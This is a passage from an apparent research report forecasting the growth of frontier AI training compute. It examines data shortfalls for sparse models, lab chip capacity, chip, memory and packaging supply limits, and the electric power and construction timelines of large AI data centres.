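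The estimates more or less assume that the largest run keeps pace with total compute, so they are not evidence that it does. The 300 MW is 15–30% of the 1–2 GW that the analyst thinks a leading developer had at the end of 2025, and the 3 GW is 30% of the 10 GW expected at the end of 2027. If developers gave pretraining a tenth of their power instead, the 2028 figure would fall to about 7 × 10^27 FLOP.

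Some evidence supports the assumption that the two grow together over longer periods. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's fourfold annual growth in 2024 and 2025 roughly matches the 4–5x growth of frontier training runs, but two years is a short record.

### Sparse models and the data shortfall

The analyst also expects larger runs to need more data than developers have. This depends on how sparse the models are, meaning how few of their parameters are used for each token. A sparser mixture-of-experts model gets better results from the same compute but needs more training tokens per active parameter. The analyst assumes 120 tokens per active parameter when one parameter in eight is active and 240 when one in thirty is, compared with 20 under the Chinchilla rule for dense models.

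Combining these ratios with the formula 6 × active parameters × tokens shows how quickly sparse models run through data. The analyst assumes a stock of 200 trillion different tokens, perhaps half of them text, which is less than half of the lowest figure in Epoch AI's 2024 range. Without repeating any data, that stock supports:

| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
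| Dense | 20 | 1.2 × 10^28 |
| One parameter in eight active | 120 | 2 × 10^27 |
| One parameter in thirty active | 240 | 1 × 10^27 |

A 2026 run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP fits within the limit for the less sparse design, using about 160 trillion tokens. The analyst expects developers to move to the sparser design by 2028, when a group of servers should have enough memory for hundreds of trillions of parameters. All of a model's parameters have to be in memory while it serves users, even those that are inactive for a given token.

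A 2028 run would ideally use 900 trillion tokens, about 4.5 times the assumed stock. The analyst expects developers to handle the shortfall partly by training on the data about twice and partly by making the model about twice as large as would otherwise be best. The run would still perform 2 × 10^28 FLOP, but each FLOP would improve the model less. With unlimited data, the extra compute and greater sparsity together would be equivalent to about 30 times the compute of the 2026 run. The analyst guesses that the shortfall would reduce this to 20 times.

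A data shortage of this kind reduces the return on making a run larger, though it doesn't cap the run's size. Developers might then put more of their chips into reinforcement learning or inference, and total compute could keep growing while the largest pretraining run fell behind. The EU's rules count reinforcement learning towards training compute, so a model's official total could grow even if its pretraining compute didn't.

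### What capacity data can show

Outsiders know more about developers' total capacity than about their training runs. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for five leading labs in its AI Chip Users explorer. The evidence differs from lab to lab:

| Lab | Main evidence | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own figure for power, 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
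| Google DeepMind | Google's chips, and an estimate of DeepMind's share | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | An OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's power at 1.4 GW | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips, and an estimate of the lab's share | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Company statements and satellite images | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

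Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales about a quarter earlier. It divides the added power among the chip types according to how much each draws in a server (1,275 watts for an H100, 1,833 for a GB200), allows about 14% more for other equipment, and converts the chips to H100-equivalents.

The figure for DeepMind involves more guesswork. About 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were running. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the half that goes to Google's cloud business and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total.

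These estimates cover the chips available to each lab for research, training and inference together, and don't show how many were used for training or were idle. Epoch AI roughly estimates from press reports that R&D accounted for about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 and about 60% of Anthropic's. The capacity estimates do set an upper limit on training. Under the unofficial analyst's assumptions about speed and utilisation, all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed about 10^28 FLOP in three months, well above the 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP needed for a run of that size.

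Forecasters can't infer the size of a training run from the size of a cluster, even one built to train frontier models. Meta said in 2024 that it would use a new cluster of 100,000 H100s for this purpose, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. A developer could use that capacity for one very large run or for hundreds of experiments.

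### What would settle the question

Developers could settle much of this by publishing the compute used in their largest runs, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. Anthropic could have disclosed at least the share used for training in its IPO filing, but the company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and Tom's Hardware found no breakdown between training and research.

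A stable training share would also help, even without figures for every run. If final runs took close to 10% of a developer's R&D compute over three or four generations of models, forecasters could estimate the size of those runs from its R&D spending. One generation is not enough to establish a stable share, because a company can postpone a run for reasons unrelated to its capacity. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), even as its half-yearly compute bill nearly quadrupled. The public record covers only one year at each of three companies. OpenAI's figures are for the year of GPT-4.5, which accounted for most of the spending on final runs, so the share could be quite different in the year of GPT-5.

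## Whether chip supply is the limit

In late 2026, manufacturers can't make enough AI chips to meet demand. The shortage was worst in advanced packaging at first, then in memory, and it now extends to the factories that make the processors. It limits the industry's total compute more directly than it limits the largest training run, because even a record run needs only a few percent of the world's AI chips.

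### From wafer to server

A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, and the manufacturer then cuts the wafer into dies. Logic dies do the arithmetic. Manufacturers name each generation of their process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser circuits, and the AI chips of 2025 used 3–5 nm logic. Memory makers stack dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, to make HBM, which supplies the logic dies with data. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then places the logic dies and HBM on an interposer, a layer of silicon with very dense wiring, in a packaging process it calls CoWoS. Server makers mount the finished chips on boards with ordinary processors, memory and cooling.

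| Step | Main producers | Share of 2025 output used by four AI chip designers | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC (about 90%) | About 12% | Several years for a new fab |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 90% | Several years for a new fab, less to convert DRAM lines |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Over 90% | Up to eight months for tools, more with a new building |
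| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | No comparable estimate | Less than for chip factories |

The shares come from Epoch AI, which covered Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It estimated logic supply at 3.2–3.5 million wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by estimated wafer prices, then scaling up for the rest of the market. It valued HBM supply at $31.6 billion, based on Micron's statements about market size, and took packaging capacity of 580,000–625,000 wafers from industry analysts. TSMC makes a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before, so Epoch AI shifted each supply figure in time to match.

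To estimate demand, Epoch AI added the growth in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories to the number of chips each designer sold. It then used each chip's die sizes and amount of memory, and the proportion of defective parts, to calculate what had gone into making the chips. They used roughly 400,000 logic wafers, about 12% of the supply.

Neither TSMC nor the designers disclose most of these figures, and estimates of them vary slightly. Epoch AI's later *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four designers used about 11% of advanced logic and still took 80–85% of packaging after TSMC expanded it during 2025. The gap between the two shares is far too large for such small revisions to matter.

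The evidence of a shortage of HBM and CoWoS packaging is that suppliers have sold out and raised prices. AI chip designers' high share of purchases does not prove a shortage, because almost nobody else buys these products and the share would be high even if there were plenty of both. The share indicates how much capacity AI could still take from other customers.

Less is known about servers, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* covers only the chip and its board. One problem in making servers is a shortage of parts. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺* reports that, according to the market research firm TrendForce, Nvidia booked circuit boards, storage and a special glass cloth early. Google and others ordered later, and missing parts held back their output.

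### Taking over capacity and building it

If AI uses a given share of a factory's output, the most it can grow without any new capacity is:

maximum growth = 1 ÷ AI's share

By displacing every other customer, AI could increase its use of advanced logic about eightfold from its 12% share, but its use of HBM or packaging only 1.1x from 90%. Taking over existing capacity is fast because the buildings, machines and trained staff are already there. An AI chip designer outbids a phone maker for the same wafers, and TSMC can deliver the dies within months. Adding capacity takes longer because it requires a building, machines and months of adjustment.

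AI has been quickly using up this room for growth in logic chips. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. By the formula, the room for growth falls from about 1.7x to 1.2x. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 12%, which also covers 4 and 5 nm, but 3 nm is the process that the newest AI chips use.

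3 nm production lines are crowded partly because of bad timing. According to TrendForce, most AI chips moved from 4 nm to 3 nm between late 2025 and the end of 2026, before most phone and PC processors had moved on to 2 nm. Chip designers couldn't easily switch away from TSMC, because Samsung and Intel were behind it at 3 nm and designers commit to a manufacturer one to three years ahead. TSMC had also been slow to expand. SemiAnalysis notes that TSMC's capital expenditure did not pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began.

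The main remaining source of 3 nm capacity for AI chips is the wafers now used for phones. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of those wafers would be enough to make 700,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 AI chips. The TPUs would add about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. That would help only modestly, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

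Those extra chips would also need memory. Memory makers can switch DRAM lines to HBM, but HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity as standard DRAM, and the ratio could approach four with the newest generation, HBM4. Each switch therefore reduces the supply of standard DRAM, which AI servers also need.

China was a major buyer of HBM in 2024, and Samsung shipped an estimated $1.4 billion worth there in December alone. The four US designers made another one-time gain when new US export controls closed the Chinese market and they took up that supply.

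### What chip makers have delivered

Quarterly sales of AI computing power grew about 6x in 2023, when there was still spare capacity to take over, and have grown 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI found that the total sold to date grew at about the same pace, 2.6x in a year, and *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026.

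Some designers have grown much faster. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to an estimated 2 million H100-equivalents. It shipped about 65% more chips, around 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from shifting to more powerful chips. The estimate is supported by Broadcom's revenue from AI chips, which reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, 221% more than a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). Nvidia is still larger, with an expected average of almost 6 million H100-equivalents a quarter in 2026. A designer can grow as fast as Broadcom did by winning a larger share of TSMC's capacity, so Google's growth is weak evidence of how fast the whole industry can grow.

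All of these figures are estimates. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the 90% interval for most entries runs from about two-thirds of the central figure to one and a half times it. The unit, the H100-equivalent, is also based only on a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations and doesn't account for its memory.

Epoch AI modelled the inference capacity of the world's chips, measured as how many requests they could serve at once when AI agents work with long documents. It found that this capacity grew 4.6x in a year, while computing power grew 2.6x. Nvidia's GB300 has about eight times the modelled capacity of the older H200, largely because of its memory and faster links between chips. If developers can serve more users per chip, they can leave more chips for training. Epoch AI expects the gains to slow, because Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, adds only about 2.2x. In one test on a real model,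 the GB300 reached only about half of its modelled capacity.

### Packaging and logic in late 2026

TSMC has expanded packaging faster than any other step, but not fast enough to meet demand. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that packaging and the two most advanced logic processes were all still in short supply. The first three rows below are the estimates Epoch AI used, and the last two are industry estimates from *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware).

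| Date | CoWoS capacity, wafers a month | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6x |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9x |
| 2026 | 106,000 | 1.5x |
| 2027 (target) | 227,000 | 2.1x |

Other estimates differ a good deal. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts capacity at 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028, which is faster growth this year and slower growth afterwards. In April, TrendForce expected TSMC to increase capacity by more than 60% in 2027, but thought this would ease the shortage only slightly.

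Packaging tools that used to arrive in three to six months now take up to eight months. Testing is becoming a bottleneck too, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. TSMC is reportedly considering raising the price of its CoWoS packaging by 20%. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make interposers for TSMC in the United States, but it won't increase production until the first half of 2028.

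Demand for logic chips still far exceeds supply. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October that he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their orders while the company expands (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC expects to double its 2 nm output in 2027. That should free 3 nm lines for AI chips as phone makers move to 2 nm.

TSMC plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six factories abroad. According to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, TSMC's second Arizona fab should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, and an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028. That would be less than two years after TSMC announced the Tainan fab, whereas Edelman and Ho allowed four to five years for a new leading-edge fab. TSMC already has fabs and expansion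 plans in Tainan, which probably saves time.

TSMC is investing $60–64 billion in 2026. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion and go up to $90 billion, an increase of roughly 20–45%. That is fast for a chip manufacturer but slow compared with growth in AI compute. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's prices for advanced wafers may also rise 5–10% in 2027, and that premiums for customers who want more than their allocation could raise some costs by as much as 25%.

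### Memory and the machines behind it

Memory may take longest to recover. SK hynix says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Its long-term agreements with 14 large customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. 董 (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* that customers want more than twice as much HBM as the company can supply. Some plan to use stacks of 8 dies instead of 12 so that the same supply is enough for more AI chips.

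SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. The company has an obvious interest in forecasting a shortage, given its 80% operating margin, and its building plans are more cautious. It will put up the shells of new fabs early, but open the clean rooms in phases and install machines only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. This lets it add capacity sooner if demand holds up, while limiting its losses if demand weakens. SK hynix expects its M15X fab to reach full capacity by the end of 2026 and plans to increase output at its Yongin fab in 2027.

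DRAM prices are still rising, but more slowly. TrendForce expects contract prices for standard DRAM to rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026. Its quarterly forecasts for 2027, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), together amount to a rise of 8–31% over the year. TrendForce also expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At that price, 288 GB, the amount of memory on Nvidia's B300, would cost $6,900 to $12,700. Epoch AI puts the price of a whole B300 at roughly $40,000.

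Spending on memory can absorb much of the growth in AI budgets. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash storage would take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while the total grew by half. For every $100 these companies spend in 2026, $53 would be left for everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150 and have $48 left, about 9% less. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast for memory revenue in 2027, so the effect may be smaller. Even so, forecasters who convert capital expenditure into compute at a fixed rate risk overestimating the compute.

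Logic and memory makers also both depend on ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. ASML (2026) can make about 65 of its standard EUV machines this year and plans to make 30% more in 2027, or about 85. It is looking into another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. By October it expected demand to exceed this increased supply in both years, and some customers already wanted to order for 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Manufacturers can upgrade their existing machines to get more from them, but once AI has displaced most other customers, growth in the number of wafers will depend heavily on deliveries of new ones.

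### Chinese supply

China has far fewer AI chips than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest US site, though that figure appears to include a building due to open this month. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August, about 5% of Colossus 2, and 104,000 in late December. It projects 141,000 for early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million.

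The immediate obstacle for Huawei is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, but they will provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Half of Huawei's chips use a slower kind of memory instead of HBM. Even this output depends on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI assumes the stockpile will run out this year. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

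More memory would not be enough for Huawei to match Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China could supply in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. By then the larger problem will be each chip's performance. Export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China, so its leading manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area.

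China's shortage slightly eases the shortage elsewhere. Some Chinese cloud companies have cut their 2027 orders for server memory, and North American companies immediately took that supply, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦下修2027年記憶體產值預估 NAND價格轉跌、DRAM漲幅收斂* (2026).

### Whether chips hold growth below 5x

Chip supply limits the world's total AI compute. TSMC's packaging capacity grew 1.9x from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, while computing power sold grew at about 2.5x a year, so each packaged wafer must have provided about a third more computing power. If that improvement continues, packaging capacity would have to grow 3.7x a year for sales of computing power to grow 5x. The most ambitious target, 227,000 wafers a month in 2027, would be a 2.1x increase and would allow sales to grow about 2.9x if logic and memory supply kept up.

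The largest training run has more room to grow. If it had followed the trend of 5x a year since Grok 4, it would now need about as many chips as Colossus 2 has. The table extends this trend, assuming that runs still last 100 days at 30% utilisation. It also assumes that the total number of H100-equivalents sold, 20 million by the end of 2025, keeps growing 2.6x a year. The last column is for a developer with an eighth of the world's AI compute, which was about OpenAI's share at the end of 2025.

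| End of year | Sold to date, H100-equivalents | Needed for a run on the 5x trend | Share of the developer's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 52 million | 1.5 million | 23% |
| 2027 | 135 million | 7.5 million | 44% |
| 2028 | 350 million | 38 million | 85% |
| 2029 | 910 million | 190 million | 164% |

Chip supply alone doesn't rule out a training run that keeps up with the trend today, because a developer could spare the 23% of its chips that the run would need for 100 days. By the end of 2027, such a run would need nearly half of the developer's chips, a share that Josh You considered irresponsible for OpenAI in early 2025. Chip supply is therefore likely to slow growth in the largest run's compute to below 5x in 2027 or 2028. Training for nine months instead of 100 days would delay this by about a year and a half. A developer could also take chips from its rivals or use shorter number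 formats, but none of these measures would raise the growth rate for long.

The clearest sign that the limit on chip supply had eased would be quarterly chip sales across all designers growing well above 2.5x a year. Before that, delivery times for packaging tools should fall back towards three months, and TSMC should stop charging extra for wafers beyond a customer's allocation. The dates to watch are the third quarter of 2027 for the Arizona fab and the first half of 2028 for Tainan.

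Memory prices are harder to interpret. TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices to start falling in early 2028, or in late 2027 in its pessimistic case, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫* (2026). This is partly because of new factories, but TrendForce also expects server shipments to grow more slowly in 2028, with limited electric power and stricter US policy on data centres among the possible causes. Cheaper memory means supply has caught up if chip sales are speeding up, but if they are slowing down, buyers have probably run into some other limit.

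## Whether electric power and site construction are the limit

A developer that has its chips still needs a building, cooling equipment and a large supply of electricity. Most of the largest new AI data centres have opened a few months late, but the size of the largest site has kept growing quickly. Power will probably become a tighter limit from about 2028, and it makes 5x annual growth in the compute used for the largest training run very unlikely to last until 2030.

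### From chips to gigawatts

An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but running one takes about twice that because the rest of the server and the cluster also use power, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute. A server with eight H100s also contains ordinary processors, networking and cooling equipment, and draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. Further overheads in large clusters bring the total to about 1,500 W per chip. This matches xAI's first Colossus, which needed 150 MW when it had 100,000 H100s.

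Analysts usually start from a site's IT power, the capacity that its computing equipment needs, and multiply it by a factor for cooling and other overhead:

site power = number of chips × server power per chip × overhead factor

Across the data-centre industry, the overhead factor fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022. The largest cloud companies' sites are typically below 1.3, and Google reports an average of 1.1. The factor can't fall below 1, so better cooling can save little more power, at most 9% in Google's case. A site needs enough capacity for the times when cooling uses the most power, so Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses peak factors of about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

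Companies don't always state whether a power figure covers only the IT equipment or the whole site. The developer Vantage gives 1.4 GW of IT power for a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) converts to about 2 GW in total.

Newer chips do the same work with less power. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. That is about 845 W per H100-equivalent, a third less than an H100 needs in its server. With an overhead factor of 1.4, the whole site needs about 1.7 GW. But the saving depends on the chip. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which uses the company's own chips, needs about 1,270 W of IT power per H100-equivalent.

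EPRI cites two estimates of the annual gain in chips' operations per watt, 40% for nine widely used AI chips released since 2019 and 26% for a broader set of 47 graphics chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2024, while its IT power has doubled every ten months. Those rates equal 3.3x and 2.3x a year, so computing capacity per watt has grown about 1.4x a year, roughly in line with the higher estimate.

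The power that the largest training run needs follows from three growth rates:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

In EPRI's example, compute grows 4x a year, runs become 1.26x longer and hardware 1.4x more efficient, so power grows about 2.3x. For its forecast, EPRI assumed that compute would grow 4.2x a year, run length 1.1x to 1.2x and efficiency 1.33x to 1.52x. The upper efficiency figure includes a switch to 8-bit arithmetic. EPRI combined these inputs with the historical trend and forecast that power would grow 2.2x to 2.9x a year. The largest runs, which used 100–150 MW in 2025, would then need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

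The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) took its 4–16 GW range from Epoch AI's forecast and judged that about 10 GW was likely to be feasible. Epoch AI was more cautious about its own forecast. It had not modelled supply limits in detail and doubted whether the upper end of the range was feasible by 2030.

The forecast also doesn't cover growth at 5x a year with runs of constant length. A run with Grok 4's compute, lasting 100 days at 30% utilisation, needs about 190,000 H100s. At 1,500 W each, that is 0.29 GW. The table extends this from July 2025 to July 2030, with efficiency improving 1.4x a year:

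| Growth in training compute | Growth in power | Power in 2030, 100-day run | Power in 2030, nine-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 3.6x a year | 170 GW | 62 GW |
| 4x a year | 2.9x a year | 55 GW | 20 GW |
| 3.3x a year | 2.4x a year | 21 GW | 8 GW |
| 2.5x a year | 1.8x a year | 5 GW | 2 GW |

If training compute grew 5x a year, a 100-day run in 2030 would need more power than the US industrial sector, which used 120 GW on average in 2025. A nine-month run would still need about 31 GW, even if 8-bit arithmetic doubled efficiency again. With 10 GW, a developer could perform about 9 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days or 2.5 × 10^29 in nine months. The nine-month figure is close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible, but it depends on training runs becoming much longer than they seem to be now.

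### Ways to get power

Most data centres connect to the grid, and in many places the wait for a connection is long. Before connecting a large site or a new power plant, the grid operator studies how it would change the flow of power and whether lines and substations need upgrades. The magazine Works in Progress reports that the median wait for a power plant was less than 20 months in 2005 and later rose to 55 months. Data centres in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market for them, wait up to seven years for power, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

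Developers can avoid the worst queues for grid connections by choosing where they build. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that New Carlisle and Microsoft's Fairwater sites rely on the grid. New Carlisle is the second-largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) finds new capacity emerging outside the traditional data-centre markets, which suggests that developers increasingly choose sites for their power and land.

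Developers can also generate power on site, usually with gas turbines. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that xAI brought the first Colossus online this way in 122 days, with 140 MW of power. Colossus 2 had its first 239 MW of IT power about eight months after land clearing began. At least three of the seven US sites in Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, will use on-site gas plants to avoid the grid queue. Epoch AI expects this to save time but raise the cost.

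On-site power can be temporary. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects, reports that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has plans for about 1,180 MW of turbines, nearly enough for the whole campus. Up to 29 are GE Vernova units of about 34 MW each, so Crusoe, which is building the site, can add power in small steps. It ordered the first ten in December 2024, when only one building had its shell. The turbines may supply training runs first and become backup once the full grid connection is working. Training tolerates interruptions better than a service with users waiting for answers.

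Building this quickly has brought legal trouble. xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, and two environmental law groups sued xAI, alleging that it was running turbines without permits. The plaintiffs believed there were 33 turbines, but the state's environmental regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. When the NAACP asked a court to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. A ruling against xAI could therefore take a large amount of working compute offline, a risk that grid-connected sites don't face.

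Batteries help with short gaps and peaks but run down within a few hours, so they can't replace a power plant. They could, however, help a data centre use the grid's spare capacity. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of their equipment is partly idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that the US grid would have 76 GW to spare for data centres if they partly shut down at those peaks, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25% (equivalent to about 22 hours a year at zero power). The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke report that roughly 100 GW of data centres could connect in the near term without new power plants or lines. Both figures probably rest on the same research, so they shouldn't count as independent support.

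Flexible operation is harder than these totals suggest. Training needs a high and steady supply, and developers lose the use of very expensive chips whenever they cut power use. Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already operate flexibly if it were easy. The totals also cover the whole grid, while a 2 GW site needs its spare capacity in one place.

Spreading a training run across several sites makes power easier to find, though the run still needs just as much of it. The largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW, so a 10 GW run would probably have to draw on several plants. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites and thousands of kilometres. Companies have already synchronised training between data centres 15 to 50 miles apart, according to EPRI, and Google DeepMind has trained models across more than one campus. Epoch AI expects developers to build single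 sites of several gigawatts before they rely on long-distance training.

### Whether developers can pay their way past a shortage

CSIS argues that power is the tightest limit on US AI. It says developers care far more about how soon they can get electricity than about its price or access to land. It considers even high-end chips a secondary concern, because the largest cloud companies can't power all the chips they have. Anthropic has projected that US AI will need at least 50 GW by 2028 and says meeting that need will be a significant challenge. US electricity demand grew by less than 1% a year for two decades, and the power industry lost the habit of building quickly.

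Works in Progress agrees that electricity is the main bottleneck, but attributes this to delays in connecting new sites and power plants to the grid, not to a shortage of energy.

Ostrovsky thinks US power supply will probably keep up. Power plants haven't expanded much because demand hasn't grown. Power also costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford the power.

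The costs support Ostrovsky on this point. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a gigawatt of server power at $44 billion, including $30 billion for IT hardware. Running one gigawatt for a year uses 8.8 billion kWh, which costs $1.3–1.8 billion at 15 to 20 cents per kWh, the range of inflation-adjusted average US prices since 2000. Even if on-site generation doubled the price, the developer would pay less than $2 billion more a year. If the same computing speed gets 1.3x cheaper each year, $30 billion of chips lose about $7 billion of their value when left unused for a year. A developer should therefore pay a lot to avoid waiting, as xAI did when it rented generators.

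This argument works better for one company than for the whole industry. A rich developer can outbid others for turbines or for a site with a spare substation, but how much the industry can build in total still depends on how fast manufacturers and utilities can expand. Developers also need permits and the consent of local towns, which they can't buy.

### Building a site in phases

A large AI data centre opens one building, or one part of a building, at a time. Crews clear the land, put up the shell, install power and cooling equipment, and add racks and cables. Epoch AI tracks these steps through satellite images and permits. Unless it has better evidence, it assumes a building starts operating 150 days after the roof is complete, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't yet in place.

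Even careful analysts can misjudge from satellite images how much power a site is using. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that 600 MW was in operation at Abilene, then halved the figure after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW of IT power was in use. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

As of November 2025, the sites that Epoch AI tracked had taken, or were expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power. Epoch AI (2025) reported that month that gigawatt-scale sites can be built in two years or less. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene is fairly typical. Land clearing began in June 2024, and the first two buildings were probably working by September 2025. The whole project took 29 months, and by 1 November 2026 the site had 824 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's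 *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), or about 1.2 GW in total.

Colossus 2 was built faster, partly because xAI started next to an existing building. Land clearing began in February 2025. By September the site had enough chillers (121) to cool about 200 MW, but the gas turbines weren't fully connected. The first 110,000 chips started running in October, once the turbines were connected. Capacity stayed the same until at least January 2026 while more turbines, batteries and cooling equipment arrived. It doubled by April and almost doubled again by mid-June, to 946 MW of IT power.

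Forecasts and company plans from 2025 can now be compared with the results:

| Site | Expected in 2025 | Outcome or latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1 GW in February 2026 | Passed 1 GW between April and mid-June 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1 GW in July 2026, 1.2 GW during 2026 | About 0.6 GW in late May, 1.2 GW by 1 November |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | First phase in March 2026, complete in September 2027 | First phase by mid-April 2026, complete in the second quarter of 2028 |
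| Meta Hyperion | 1.5 GW by the end of 2027 | No capacity yet, first phase expected in January 2028 |

The gigawatt figures for Colossus 2 and Abilene are for total power. Abilene was finished in 2026, as the companies had planned, although it may have passed 1 GW up to four months later than Epoch AI forecast. The first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin was about a month late, but the completion date has slipped by seven to nine months. Hyperion is still roughly on schedule, but no chips are running there yet, so it hasn't reached the steps that delayed the others.

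In November 2025, Epoch AI named five sites that it said would probably pass 1 GW by July 2026. They were Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta, which it called borderline. At least four of the five missed their dates. New Carlisle appears to have passed 1 GW in about March instead of January. Prometheus and the Atlanta site had 676 and 636 MW of IT power in November 2026, so they were probably still below 1 GW even if their total power was 1.4 times their IT power.

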